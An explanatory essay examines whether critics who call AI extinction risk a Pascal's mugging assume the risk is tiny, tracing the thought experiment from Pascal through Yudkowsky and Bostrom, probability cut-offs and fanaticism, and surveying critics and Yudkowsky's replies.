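# Does Calling AI Risk a Pascal's Mugging Assume That the Risk Is Tiny?

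## What makes an argument a Pascal's mugging?

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. A stranger asks for a small sum and promises, or threatens, something enormous in return. The victim is almost sure that the stranger is lying. But under the standard rule for weighing uncertain outcomes, the victim should pay, because the stakes are so large that even a tiny chance that the stranger is telling the truth outweighs the cost. Most people find this absurd, and philosophers have argued since 2007 about where the reasoning goes wrong, or whether it does.

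The name is now also used in disputes about artificial intelligence. Many people in the field believe that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster. Some critics reply that this concern is a Pascal's mugging, and that sensible people may dismiss it because it combines vast stakes with a negligible chance. Whether the reply is fair depends on what makes an argument a Pascal's mugging, and the best way to find out is to look at the original cases.

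### Pascal's wager

The pattern comes from Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician, who argued in his *Pensées* that a prudent person should bet on God. Hájek and Jackson set out the argument in modern form in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*. Let p be the probability that God exists. Someone who wagers for God gets an infinite reward if God exists and something finite if not. Someone who wagers against God gets something finite either way. Any positive number multiplied by infinity is infinity, so wagering for God has the higher expected value for any p above zero, whether one half or one in a trillion.

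Critics have long objected that Pascal's wager works even if the probability that God exists is negligible and unsupported by evidence, and that it ignores rival gods who would reverse the payoff. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) mentions a "Professor God" who admits only atheists to heaven. If this deity has any positive probability of existing, disbelief also has an infinite expected reward, so the calculation no longer favors either side.

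### The mugger arrives

Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and early proponent of the view that AI could wipe out humanity, replaced the infinite payoff in Pascal's wager with a finite one. He reasoned that infinities are all the same size, so it is easy to argue that the payoffs promised by rival gods cancel out, but finite payoffs need not. In his version, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers "from outside the Matrix" (the simulated world of the 1999 film) to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people.

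That number is finite but far too large to write out. In this notation, 3↑3 is 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3 to the 27th power, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes. The number in the threat has one more arrow and is vastly larger still.

He chose it to make trouble for a formal theory of evidence. Solomonoff induction gives each hypothesis a prior (the probability it has before one takes the evidence under discussion into account) that shrinks with the length of the shortest computer program able to specify the hypothesis. Each extra bit of program halves the prior. This looks like a harsh enough penalty for talk of magic powers. But a very short program can specify 3↑↑↑↑3, so the size of a threat can grow much faster than the penalty does. Write a decimal point, then as many zeros as the Bible is long, then a 1. Multiply by 3↑↑↑↑3 and the product is still, near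 enough, 3↑↑↑↑3. (Later writers proposed a leverage penalty, which lowers the prior of a claim in proportion to the number of people it says one can affect.)

Opposite possibilities don't cancel out here as they did with the gods. The stranger might instead kill all those people only if the victim *did* pay. But unless that is exactly as probable as the original threat, the difference in probability, multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3, outweighs every ordinary consideration. Yudkowsky worried that an AI built to calculate this way would let such a threat override everything else, whereas a human would laugh and walk off. He had no solution, but wrote that he would sooner question his own grasp of rationality than hand over the five dollars.

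Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, retold the story as a dialogue with numbers small enough to work through. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he has to bargain, and he starts with ordinary money. Pascal allows a 1-in-1,000 chance that the man will keep a promise, so the mugger offers to repay 2,000 times the 10 livres in Pascal's wallet. Pascal reasonably refuses, because the promise becomes less likely to be kept as it grows, and a stranger is much less likely to come back with 20,000 livres than with 100.

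So the mugger makes a promise whose probability won't fall as the reward grows. He claims magic powers from the Seventh Dimension and offers days of happy life instead of cash. Pascal puts the chance that the powers are real at one in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵). The mugger then asks how likely it is that he has the powers and will use them to deliver on any promise, however extravagant, and Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). Because that probability applies to promises of every size, the mugger can offer enough happy days to persuade Pascal to hand over his wallet.

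What happens next depends on expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value times its probability. Hájek and Jackson illustrate it with a coin toss that pays $10 on heads and costs $1 on tails. The bet's expected value is (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −1), or $4.50, and declining is worth nothing, so someone who maximizes expected value takes the bet. Bostrom's Pascal maximizes expected value. He counts 2,000 happy days as exactly twice as good as 1,000, has no aversion to risk, and sets no upper limit on how good an outcome can be.

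To him the money in the wallet is worth one happy day. A promise of 10¹⁶ days would be worth 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁶ = 1 day, which makes the trade exactly even. The mugger, feeling generous, promises 10¹⁸:

10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 days, against 1 day for the wallet.

Pascal sees no flaw in the mathematics. His last objection is a doubt about infinite values, but the mugger assures him that everything on offer is finite, and Pascal pays.

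### Which part of the offer is suspect

Suppose Pascal had been more skeptical and put the probability at 10⁻³⁰. The mugger would have promised 10³² days, and the product would again have been 100. Naming a lower probability doesn't help Pascal, because the mugger can always promise more days. The argument relies on the size of the promise and works for any fixed probability above zero.

A simple check is to calculate how large the prize must be for the action to break even. If the action costs c and succeeds with probability p, the prize must be worth c/p. At a probability of 1 in 10, Pascal needs a prize worth ten wallets, and plenty of ordinary benefits are that large. At 10⁻¹⁶, he needs a prize worth ten quadrillion wallets, so only an astronomical promise is large enough.

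High stakes alone therefore don't make an argument a Pascal's mugging. *Tiny probabilities of great value*, an essay on utilitarianism.net, compares a charity that saves one life for certain with one that has a 1 percent chance of saving 1,000. The second will very probably save nobody, but its expected value is ten lives. A donor might still prefer the sure thing, but it would be odd to call the second charity's appeal a mugging. Raising the number of lives while keeping the chance at 1 percent would only strengthen its case. Yudkowsky later complained that people had begun to use his term for any high-stakes appeal, whatever the probability.

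A Pascal's mugging is a case in which a huge promised or threatened outcome makes an action look worthwhile even though the action has a negligible chance of making a difference. Whether an argument fits this definition depends heavily on what counts as "negligible".

### How small is tiny?

Some philosophers would avoid Pascal's mugging by treating every probability below some cut-off as zero. On this view, a probability below the cut-off is Pascalian, and one should ignore it however large the stakes. But the proposed cut-offs differ by more than eleven orders of magnitude.

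In 1777 the naturalist Buffon set the cut-off for ignoring a probability at 1 in 10,000. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, he reasoned that a healthy man of fifty-six gives no thought to dying within the next twenty-four hours, although mortality tables put the odds at only 10,189 to 1 against. To get from what people do ignore to what they ought to ignore, Buffon's argument needs the premise that everyday reactions to risk are rational. Condorcet, on similar grounds, chose 1 in 144,768, a little under 10⁻⁵. The mathematician Émile Borel is usually credited with a cut-off of one in a million, 10⁻⁶. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton (2019) argues that we should discount very small probabilities to zero regardless of the utilities involved. Other writers usually attribute to him a cut-off of 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, or one in two quadrillion,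 which is far lower than the older ones.

By that last figure, Bostrom's Pascal can only just dismiss the offer, because his probability of 10⁻¹⁶ is below it by a factor of five. The 10⁻¹⁵ that he gave to the mugger's merely *having* magic powers is above it, so a slightly more trusting Pascal would have had to take the offer seriously.

*Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging* (2025), a forum post that lists possible cut-offs with an objection to each, includes a probability of roughly one in a billion, suggested by the philosopher Christian Tarsney. He argues that we are always uncertain how much good the world will contain regardless of what we do, and that when this uncertainty is large enough, a sufficiently small chance of a vast payoff no longer makes one option clearly better than another. His argument permits ignoring the long shot but doesn't require it. The post also lists, half in jest,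 a cut-off of 10 percent for anyone who goes by "vibes" and thinks it paranoid to worry about unlikely things.

People's behavior is some evidence of where the line falls. Gregory Lewis (2022), in *Most small probabilities aren’t pascalian*, points out that societies routinely spend effort on risks of around one in a million, and that most of us regard this as ordinary prudence. Jet engines fail about once in 400,000 flight hours, and an engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Pilots still rehearse engine failures in simulators and plan for one before each take-off. In an election with more than ten million voters, the chance of casting the decisive vote can be below one in a million, yet few people consider voting a Pascal's mugging. Astronomers track asteroids even though the probability of a "planet killer" arriving is about 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ per century.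 Lewis concludes that the worry about muggings doesn't apply to probabilities of one in a million or above. He finds 10⁻¹⁰ "reasonably pascalian" and 10⁻² definitely not.

Lewis's examples show less than they seem to, because hardly anyone weighs these risks one flight or one drive at a time. The lifetime chance of dying in a car crash is about 1 in 100, and people habitually wear seat belts more because of that risk than because of the risk on any one trip. Lewis recognizes this problem and suggests that a risk doesn't count as a Pascal's mugging if its probability reaches one in a million on at least one reasonable way of dividing it up. He also grants that we may overspend on some precautions, but says the mistake in those cases is that the costs exceed the expected benefits, which we discover by calculating those benefits rather than refusing to. That seems right, and it makes one in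 a million a sensible default threshold for precautions that require little sacrifice. It doesn't establish that people should make very large sacrifices at such odds.

### Why philosophers disagree about ignoring tiny probabilities

A probability cut-off doesn't settle the question, because whether a risk falls below it depends on how the risk is described. A risk of 1 in 100 per century is also a risk of about 1 in 5 billion per minute. Someone who ignores every probability below one in a billion would act on the risk when it is described per century but never when it is described per minute. Shuffling a deck of cards is a more extreme case. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, any particular order of the 52 cards has a probability of about 1 in 8 × 10⁶⁷, so someone who ignored all outcomes that improbable would ignore every possible result of the shuffle. The philosopher Nicholas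 Smith lets the cut-off vary from one decision to the next, so that nobody has to ignore half a million one-in-a-million risks together. But then the rule no longer fixes in advance which probabilities are too small to consider.

Maximizing expected value without a cut-off for small probabilities leads to fanaticism, at least if there is no upper limit to how good outcomes can be. Fanaticism is the view that a tiny probability of a good enough outcome is better than a certainty of a modest one. Hájek and Jackson give the example of a donation that will certainly save 1,000 people from malaria. If fanaticism is true, a 1-in-10,000 chance of some better outcome, perhaps saving a billion lives, is better than saving the 1,000. The same is true of a one-in-a-quadrillion chance if the outcome is good enough, which many people find hard to accept.

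They may have no better alternative. Nick Beckstead concluded in his doctoral dissertation that every way of handling such cases has very unpalatable results, and Beckstead and Thomas develop the problem in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. Someone who is certain of a good outcome could trade it for a 99 percent chance of one a thousand times better, then keep making trades that each multiply the value by a thousand and the probability by 0.99. Each trade looks worthwhile, but after 4,000 of them the chance of getting anything at all is about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸.

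Someone who accepts every trade and agrees that the last ticket is better than the first is reckless, which here means the same as fanatical. Someone who stops somewhere along the chain is timid, because they refuse a prize a thousand times better to avoid a slightly lower chance of winning. The remaining option is to say that every trade was an improvement but the last ticket is no better than the first. That means giving up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

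Philosophers still disagree about fanaticism. According to Hájek and Jackson's survey, Hayden Wilkinson defends it by arguing that denying it commits one to worse things, and Petra Kosonen argues that people who discount small probabilities expose themselves to a series of bets that is guaranteed to lose them money. Jeffrey Russell finds plausible principles on both sides and calls the situation "unstable".

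The tiny probability may be only part of what is wrong with the mugger's offer. Hájek and Jackson relay a case in which a warlord will release a medicine that saves millions if I give her my wallet and it then snows in Los Angeles next week. Paying her seems far more reasonable than paying the mugger, even though snow there is extremely unlikely. One natural explanation is that weather records support some estimate of the chance of snow, while Pascal's estimate of 10⁻¹⁶ had no basis and could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* makes a related argument for rounding some tiny probabilities to zero, based on what we can know about them. On this view, a one-in-a-million chance may deserve attention if it is well supported, but not if it is made up. Pascal's wager had the same weakness as the mugger's offer, since it required only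 a possibility and no evidence for it.

### The probability of what?

In Bostrom's story, the probability that the mugger is honest is also the probability that paying him makes a difference, because an honest mugger will deliver the promised happy days only if he is paid. Arguments about catastrophe involve two separate probabilities. The catastrophe probability, often called p(doom), is the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster within some stated period. The difference probability is the probability that a particular action, donation or policy prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened.

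According to a summary of *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, Kosonen distinguishes two arguments for ignoring extinction risks. One is that the catastrophes are too improbable to bother with (the Low Risks Argument). The other is that we are too unlikely to change whether extinction occurs (the No Difference Argument). She rejects both, but someone could accept either one without the other. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour (2021) bases a mugging entirely on the small probability of making a difference. His mugger claims no magic, and appeals instead to realistic estimates of the minute probability that an everyday act could affect the future of humanity.

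The difference probability equals the catastrophe probability times the chance that the action would avert a catastrophe that was otherwise going to happen. Suppose, for illustration, that the catastrophe probability over a century is 1 in 10, and that a donation would have a 1 in 100 million chance of averting a catastrophe that was otherwise going to happen. The difference probability is then 1 in a billion, which is about the level at which Tarsney would permit us to ignore it. If the catastrophe probability were itself 1 in a billion, no donation could have a difference probability higher than that.

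## Who calls AI risk a Pascal's mugging, and what do they claim?

Critics who compare concern about AI to a Pascal's mugging disagree about what is wrong with that concern. Some think a catastrophe is too unlikely to worry about. Some object to supporters who say that even a negligible chance of one would justify work to prevent it. Others doubt that a particular charity or donor could make any difference, or complain that the probabilities are made up. Many critics make several of these complaints, and hardly any say how probable they think a catastrophe is.

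### Doubts about one charity

Much of the early argument was about whether to give money to the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded to work out how to make advanced AI safe. GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors, didn't think the Institute was a good place to give. But GiveWell (2010) acknowledged "enormous risks and upsides associated with artificial intelligence" and thought it a shame that so many people laughed the subject off.

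In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky (2012) argued that the Institute's claims about the importance of its work were wrong and poorly defended, and that the work might even make an AI catastrophe more likely. He also rejected the common argument that even a small chance of the Institute being right was reason enough to donate. He pointed out that the Institute's own representatives wanted support only if their arguments were strong and the organization ran well. He objected to a charity relying on the size of the stakes instead of giving donors a strong reason to expect results, but he never held that vast stakes disqualify a cause.

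A critic on LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, put the doubt about results more bluntly. In the thread *Nick Szabo: Beware Pascal's Scams* (2012), a defender of the Institute said that its staff considered the risk quite probable and had explicitly rejected Pascalian reasoning. The critic replied that the Institute's work must also be likely to avert the risk, which seemed "incredibly improbable by any reasonable estimate". For a donation to matter, the Institute has to succeed where everyone else would have failed without it. On this view, the donation could be a waste of money even if the catastrophe is likely.

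Another participant replied that we can dismiss a perpetual motion machine in advance because known physics rules it out, but that nobody had comparable knowledge showing that work on safe AI must fail. The work might be impossibly hard, or it might only require applying standard mathematics. That is a fair answer to "incredibly improbable", but it doesn't show that this particular charity would succeed. The critic's complaint is just as limited, since someone could accept all of it and still want governments or better-equipped researchers to work on the problem.

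### "Even a tiny chance would be enough"

Some MIRI supporters did argue from tiny chances. Karnofsky (2016) recalled that most of those he had met relied on the importance of the goal, saying that "even an infinitesimal chance of success would make it the best charity". For some time he thought his main disagreement with them was about how to handle Pascal's mugging.

The journalist Dylan Matthews heard much the same thing at a 2015 effective altruism conference on Google's campus in California. Effective altruists use evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. In Vox's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), Matthews complained that their movement, once devoted mostly to fighting global poverty, was increasingly funding computer science research to prevent an AI apocalypse. Several attendees told him that poverty was a "rounding error" by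 comparison.

Matt Ball's blog reprinted a passage by Matthews under the title *My expected value is bigger than yours* (2021). In it, Matthews describes the common response that "even if there's a very, very, very small likelihood of us decreasing AI risk", the work still beats fighting poverty, because 10⁵² people might exist in the future. He replies with the example of a wizard who says that humanity will go extinct unless he gets $10 to cast a spell. Even if the wizard had far less than a trillionth of a percent chance of being right, Matthews calculates, the $10 would save 10³² lives in expectation. He calls this a Pascal's mugging and a huge problem for anyone who would fund only the prevention of extinction.

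In this version, the tiny probability comes from the supporters. Matthews doesn't need to show that an AI catastrophe is unlikely, because the people he is answering told him their conclusion would hold even if they had almost no chance of preventing one. (A *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom from the same year attributed similar arithmetic to him.) *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* agreed with Matthews that the attendees' argument was a Pascal's mugging, but objected that MIRI had disowned that argument years before.

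Dylan Evans, a writer who ran a company called Projection Point, explicitly made the Pascal's mugging charge in the same year. *The Great AI Swindle* (Evans, 2015) was his answer to a question about machines that think, which the website Edge had put to its contributors. He wrote that people who worry about unfriendly AI tend to defend spending on the problem "even if the probability of being wiped out by superintelligent machines is very low". He called this a fallacy, retold the story of the mugger, and added that it is easy to make the calculation favour the spending if you invent billions of future people who live for billions of years.

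Evans gives no probability for AI catastrophe. He says only that other risks this century are more pressing and more probable, and he grants that superintelligent machines may pose some danger. He also does not distinguish the probability of catastrophe from the probability that action would prevent it when he describes the mistake as acting on "a small chance of unfriendly AI, or a small chance of preventing it".

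Much of the rest of his essay is about motive. Evans thinks the argument flatters those who make it by casting them as saviors of mankind, and that it gives some of them an income. As evidence that their organizations don't deserve the money, he cites GiveWell's refusal to endorse any of them. But GiveWell doubted the Singularity Institute while still thinking the risks were enormous, so its refusal supports Evans's claims about the organizations but not about the worry itself.

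### Made-up numbers

In a 2012 post, Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for early work on digital currency, warned against what he called "Pascal's scams", movements that ask people to hope for or worry about very improbable outcomes with very large consequences. According to the LessWrong thread about the post, he confirmed that he had in mind singularitarians, who expect superintelligent machines to transform the world.

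*Probability* (2013), a blog post that reprints part of Szabo's argument, includes his example of a 1-in-1,000 chance of winning $1 billion. Someone who multiplies the prize by its probability should be willing to spend nearly $1 million worth of effort on it. That would be fine for a lottery, where the odds are known. Outside lotteries, Szabo argued, a low probability usually reflects poor evidence, and then "there is usually no feasible way to distinguish" 1 in 1,000 from one in a billion, which would justify only a dollar of effort.

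Szabo borrowed a term from James Franklin, who calls such estimates "low-weight probabilities" because a little more evidence would change them a great deal. Szabo expected them to fall more often than rise, because human imagination and bias inflate the original guess. This argument doesn't require the true probability to be negligible. His "very improbable" outcome, at 1 in 1,000, is ten times likelier than the risks Buffon was prepared to ignore. Szabo's concern is that nobody can tell whether the probability is 1 in 1,000 or a million times smaller.

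Matthews made the same complaint about the argument for donating to MIRI, writing that its probabilities are "literally just made up". A $1,000 gift might cut the risk of AI killing everyone by 10⁻¹⁷, which would save an astronomical number of lives in expectation. But the reduction might be dozens of orders of magnitude smaller, in which case the gift would save far less than one life. He had no confidence that anyone understood the risk well enough to say which estimate was right.

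The blogger Scott Alexander replied in Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) that even made-up numbers should be checked for plausibility. He read Matthews's smaller figure as 10⁻⁶⁶ and compared it with the chance of several unlikely events happening together. Just as a researcher is about to switch on a dangerous AI, a tornado sucks him up (10⁻¹² in any given second), a meteorite hits him (10⁻¹⁶) and terrorists blow him up (10⁻¹⁵). Trump and Sanders have also just tied in a presidential election (10⁻⁶ on Alexander's figures), and the researcher has won the Powerball lottery twice in a row (10⁻¹⁶). Multiplied together, these probabilities give 10⁻⁶⁵, which is still ten times Matthews's figure.

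Alexander is right to rule out 10⁻⁶⁶. But that doesn't establish the right number, and his reply works without one only because the stakes are so large. With 10⁵² future lives in the calculation, any reduction in risk above 10⁻⁵² saves more than one life in expectation. So he could say that you have to stretch your credulity a long way to find a number that defeats Bostrom's argument. Bostrom's mugger could say the same about his offer of happy days. Alexander called the argument philosophically shaky and said that people worried about AI neither depended on it nor used it very often.

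Matthews was complaining about estimates of what a donation achieves, and other critics have the same complaint about estimates of the catastrophe itself. An article in The Spectator (2025) called talk of p(doom) "pseudo-scientific". That criticism, if it is right, applies as much to an estimate of 90 percent as to one in a billion. The philosopher David Thorstad and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made more careful arguments about poorly supported estimates.

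### Doubts about the catastrophe itself

The simplest form of the charge is that AI won't destroy humanity, or that nobody has given any real reason to think it will. For example, *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024), an essay on a personal blog, calls the evidence that AI will destroy humanity "negligible." It compares the belief to Pascal's wager, which it says considers how bad hell would be but neglects how likely it is. Extinction by a rogue AI would be terrible, the essay argues, but so would extinction by superintelligent aliens.

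Cory Doctorow, a novelist and technology critic, made a similar comparison after appearing on a panel with the Turing Award-winning AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Bengio had said several times that the mere possibility of superhuman AI doing terrible things made it wildly irresponsible not to take precautions. In *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (Pluralistic, 2026), Doctorow called this "an AI-inflected version of Pascal's wager". He doesn't estimate how likely the risk is, but his reason is that he doesn't think AI is intelligent or that current techniques will lead to intelligence.

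Doctorow objects to the wager by asking, "how do you know when you've lost?" By his count, people have spent more than $1.4 trillion trying to bring a machine god into being, and each failure prompts a demand for more. This objection applies better to the companies building AI than to Bengio, because the money went into building what Bengio wants to guard against. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous could welcome an end to the spending. Doctorow also describes Bengio as "very certain" that superhuman AI is coming, so the low probability in the wager comes from Doctorow, not Bengio.

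In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict that superhuman AI would kill everyone. One reviewer made the same comparison, calling the thinking behind the book a form of Pascal's wager, and said that superintelligent AI belongs in science fiction. Reason's reviewer argued in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence and that the book instead offers "a daisy chain of thought experiments."

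A critic can consider an AI catastrophe very improbable without mentioning Pascal. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told *El País* in 2024 that the claim that AI could escape control and destroy humanity was "very unlikely and speculative". She gave as her reason that she didn't believe a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) quote her as an example of the skepticism they examine in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*.

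Writers can also mention Pascal without calling AI risk a Pascal's mugging. A review in The New Republic of Robert Wright's book *The God Test* opens with Pascal's wager and Diderot's retort that an imam could argue the same way. The reviewer thinks believers in godlike AI lack humility, but he grants that AI poses some threat and never says a disaster is too improbable to consider.

### Does anyone use the charge against all AI safety work?

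In 2015 Robert Wiblin, an effective altruist, complained that people were using the phrase "Pascal's mugging" to dismiss AI safety research, even though most of the researchers thought they had a real chance of affecting the outcome. Someone in the discussion that followed agreed that this would be a bad argument but wasn't sure they had ever seen anyone make it. They had the impression that people used the phrase only to answer one particular argument, about tiny chances of enormous gains.

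The published statements give some support to that doubt, at least for the years before Wiblin wrote:

| Critic | Probability mentioned | Reason offered | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2012 | Supporters' "small chance" of being right | Weak arguments and a weak organization | Donations to one charity |
| LessWrong critic, 2012 | "Incredibly improbable" that the work averts the risk | The charity must succeed where all others fail | Donations to one charity |
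| Szabo, in *Probability* | 1 in 1,000 or one in a billion, as examples | Poor evidence can't tell them apart | Movements that appeal to long odds |
| Matthews, in Vox, 2015 | 10⁻¹⁷ and a far smaller figure, as examples | Nobody knows what a donation achieves | Putting AI ahead of poverty because of future lives |
| Evans, 2015 | "Very low", attributed to supporters | Other risks are more probable | The worry, and the groups it funds |
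| *Is AI an Existential Risk?*, 2024 | None; evidence "negligible" | The fear ignores how likely the event is | The belief that AI is an existential risk |
| Doctorow, in Pluralistic, 2026 | None | AI isn't intelligent and won't become so | The worry about superhuman AI |

Karnofsky, Matthews and the LessWrong critic each criticized something narrow, and none of them needed to claim that AI is safe. Szabo criticized a whole movement, but his objection would no longer apply if better evidence appeared. Evans is the clearest exception from those years. He treated worry about unfriendly AI as a kind of foolishness found only in clever people, several months before the participant doubted that anyone held that view.

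The two most recent critics in the table come even closer to what Wiblin complained about, since both reject the fear of an AI catastrophe itself. Doctorow still wants the open, auditable "digital public goods" that Bengio hopes to build, because he sees them as a defense against corporate power. He also offers to help fight the "evil god" later if it ever appears.

Seven statements are too few to show how common the general version is, but it doesn't seem to be the usual way of dismissing AI risk. Pascal's mugging isn't among the three arguments against AI risk that Swoboda and colleagues believed to be most popular in the media. One of the three is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. They call the other two the Argument from Human Frailty and the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument.

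## Did Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue from tiny probabilities?

Some of the supporters whom Karnofsky and Matthews criticized did say that almost any chance of preventing a catastrophe would justify the work. They mostly didn't get this idea from Yudkowsky, who made Pascal's mugging famous along with Bostrom and, like him, was an early advocate of reducing the risk from AI. Yudkowsky has repeatedly rejected such arguments, although he left himself an exception that critics can fairly hold against him. Bostrom is harder to defend, because he published the argument with numbers and doesn't seem to have withdrawn it in print.

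### Large payoffs and low probabilities

Yudkowsky's 2009 post *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* began with a conversation over lunch. He was explaining why an artificial mind might need to think about numbers with no upper limit. He argued that physics might allow a civilization to last forever, and if so, missing that infinite future would outweigh every other mistake it made. Someone asked whether this was a form of Pascal's wager.

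Yudkowsky thought that the question rested on a mistake, because people who hear about an enormous payoff tend to think of "Pascal's wager" and assume, without checking, that the probability must be tiny. In his view, the problems with Pascal's wager are the minute probability and the rival gods, not the size of the reward. He saw this mistake most often in arguments about cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead in the hope that future technology can revive them. An advocate says that success could mean a thousand more years of life, and somebody answers "Pascal's wager". But Yudkowsky thought that known neuroscience would lead one to expect revival, provided that the cryonics companies survived and technology kept advancing.

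The post isn't about AI risk, but its main point applies there too, since high stakes don't show that a probability is low. Readers soon pointed out its limits. One wrote that he found the cryonics advocates' probabilities unsound, so their case did look like Pascal's wager to him. Another noted that the advocate in Yudkowsky's example talks about the payoff but offers nothing like a probability calculation. A skeptic who has heard only about the payoff can fairly ask for the probability.

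### "I'm against Pascal's Mugging"

In a later LessWrong discussion, Karnofsky wrote that many of the site's readers seemed to think an argument like Pascal's mugging was enough to make a charity outstanding. Yudkowsky asked who these people were and wrote, "I'm against Pascal's Mugging." He said he had invented the term to illustrate what he considered a fallacy. He had also said publicly that people who work on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or its long-term potential) should not argue from low probabilities of large impacts.

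He gave two reasons. First, better opportunities exist, with at least a medium probability of helping, and anyone free to move their money should prefer those. Second, people who say the probability can be as small as you like have stopped paying attention to the evidence, because nothing they could learn would change their conclusion. He thought they had also excused themselves from answering objections, which he considered rude.

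Another participant produced what looked like a counterexample. He linked to a fundraising thread in which people had discussed a figure of eight lives saved per dollar, and from there to a recorded talk in support of the Singularity Institute. Before watching it, Yudkowsky promised to renounce the talk on MIRI's behalf if it gave safe AI no better than a 1-in-2,000 chance of saving the world. He said that he didn't start long-term projects at such odds. The talk turned out to multiply four estimates:

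- 80 percent that someone eventually builds advanced AI
- 80 percent that it kills us if it has no safeguards
- 40 percent that we manage to build the safeguards
- 30 percent that current work is the reason we manage

The product is about 7.7 percent, which the talk gave as 7 percent. Yudkowsky thought some of the numbers looked too moderate, as if the speaker had picked them to sound reasonable. But he said a 7 percent chance of a large payoff was not a Pascal's wager, and that people start internet companies at those odds.

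The other participant objected to the last estimate. He argued that for a donor to rely on the 7 percent, there would have to be a 30 percent chance that humanity's survival depends on whether this particular organization gets the money, and he asked what donor could be so confident. That is a good objection to giving the Institute credit for the whole 7 percent, but it doesn't affect the first two estimates, which together imply a 64 percent chance that AI would kill everyone if nobody built safeguards.

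### Fermi's ten percent

Yudkowsky addressed this question most fully in *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager Is Even Worse* (2013). He wrote that he had always rejected Pascal's wager on practical grounds, because anyone who plans a life around a 1-in-10,000 chance of a huge payoff will almost certainly fail, unless they have underestimated the chance.

His example was Leo Szilard, the first physicist to see that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible. Szilard tried to interest Enrico Fermi in the danger, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Szilard and a colleague, Isidor Rabi, asked him why, Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" of a chain reaction, by which he meant ten percent. Rabi replied that ten percent isn't remote if we may die of it.

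Yudkowsky thought the mistake was the ten percent estimate, even though this looks like a case for multiplying a low probability by a large impact. He knew of no physical reason why a chain reaction would be unlikely, and he suspected that Fermi was playing the part of the senior skeptic. He guessed that if Fermi had expected Rabi's reply, Fermi would have said "one in ten thousand" and added that nobody can worry about such tiny probabilities.

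The example is less clear-cut than Yudkowsky made it seem. One reader quoted Herbert Anderson, who worked with Fermi at the time, as recalling that nothing then known guaranteed that splitting uranium would release neutrons, so someone had to measure it. Ten percent may therefore have been an honest guess that turned out too low, though Rabi's reply is just as good either way.

Yudkowsky went on to argue that refusing to act on tiny probabilities is sensible only if one also stops arriving at them through faulty reasoning. One such error is to list every step that has to go right while ignoring other routes to the same result. Another is to put oneself in a category such as "people who think the fate of the world depends on them" and conclude that one is probably deluded. He tested rules for this kind of reasoning by asking whether following them would doom the planet if a real danger came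 along. A rule that fails this test is a bad one, but passing it doesn't prove that a danger is real.

### The medium-probability argument

In the same post, Yudkowsky wrote that, on existential risk, he would "abjure, refute, and disclaim all forms of Pascalian reasoning". The reason he gave doesn't depend on any probability cut-off.

Suppose two projects cost the same and both aim to secure humanity's future, which has some enormous value V. One has a 5 percent chance of succeeding and the other has a one in a trillion chance. Their expected values are 0.05 × V and 10⁻¹² × V, so the first project's is 50 billion times higher. A supporter of the second project can't change that ratio by describing a bigger future, because a larger V multiplies both expected values by the same factor. Bostrom's Pascal had no alternative like the first project, since only the mugger was offering quadrillions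 of happy days.

The argument works only if a project like the first one exists. Yudkowsky expected one to exist because he thought humanity was approaching several developments that could decide its future, including AI, advanced biotechnology and molecular nanotechnology. In *Pascal's Muggle*, another post from 2013, he wrote that people alive at such a moment should expect to find a "smorgasbord" of opportunities to affect the future, and so don't need ones with tiny odds of success. In the discussion with Karnofsky, he said that if no existing project had better odds than 1 in 2,000, somebody ought to start one that did.

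This is the weakest part of his case. The arrival of powerful technology makes it likely that something will affect humanity's future, but it doesn't follow that any deliberate effort has even a 1 percent chance of improving it. The technical problem might be too hard, or the companies building AI might ignore the solution. Yudkowsky also told people who couldn't start a project themselves to give money to anyone launching one whose chance of success "is not known to be this small". A project that nobody had assessed would meet that standard, so it is much easier to meet than a requirement to show decent odds.

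### What Yudkowsky kept

Yudkowsky also weakened the disavowal in the 2013 post when he wrote that one cannot "justifiably trade off tiny probabilities of x-risk improvement" against work that does nothing to bring about a flourishing intergalactic civilization. He then said there was no need to keep track of tiny probabilities when medium-sized ones should be available. This seems to mean that if no medium-sized chances were available, he would still put a tiny chance of saving the future ahead of fighting malaria. Matthews objected to exactly that ranking in 2015. Yudkowsky's answer that we don't face this choice won't satisfy anyone who thinks we do.

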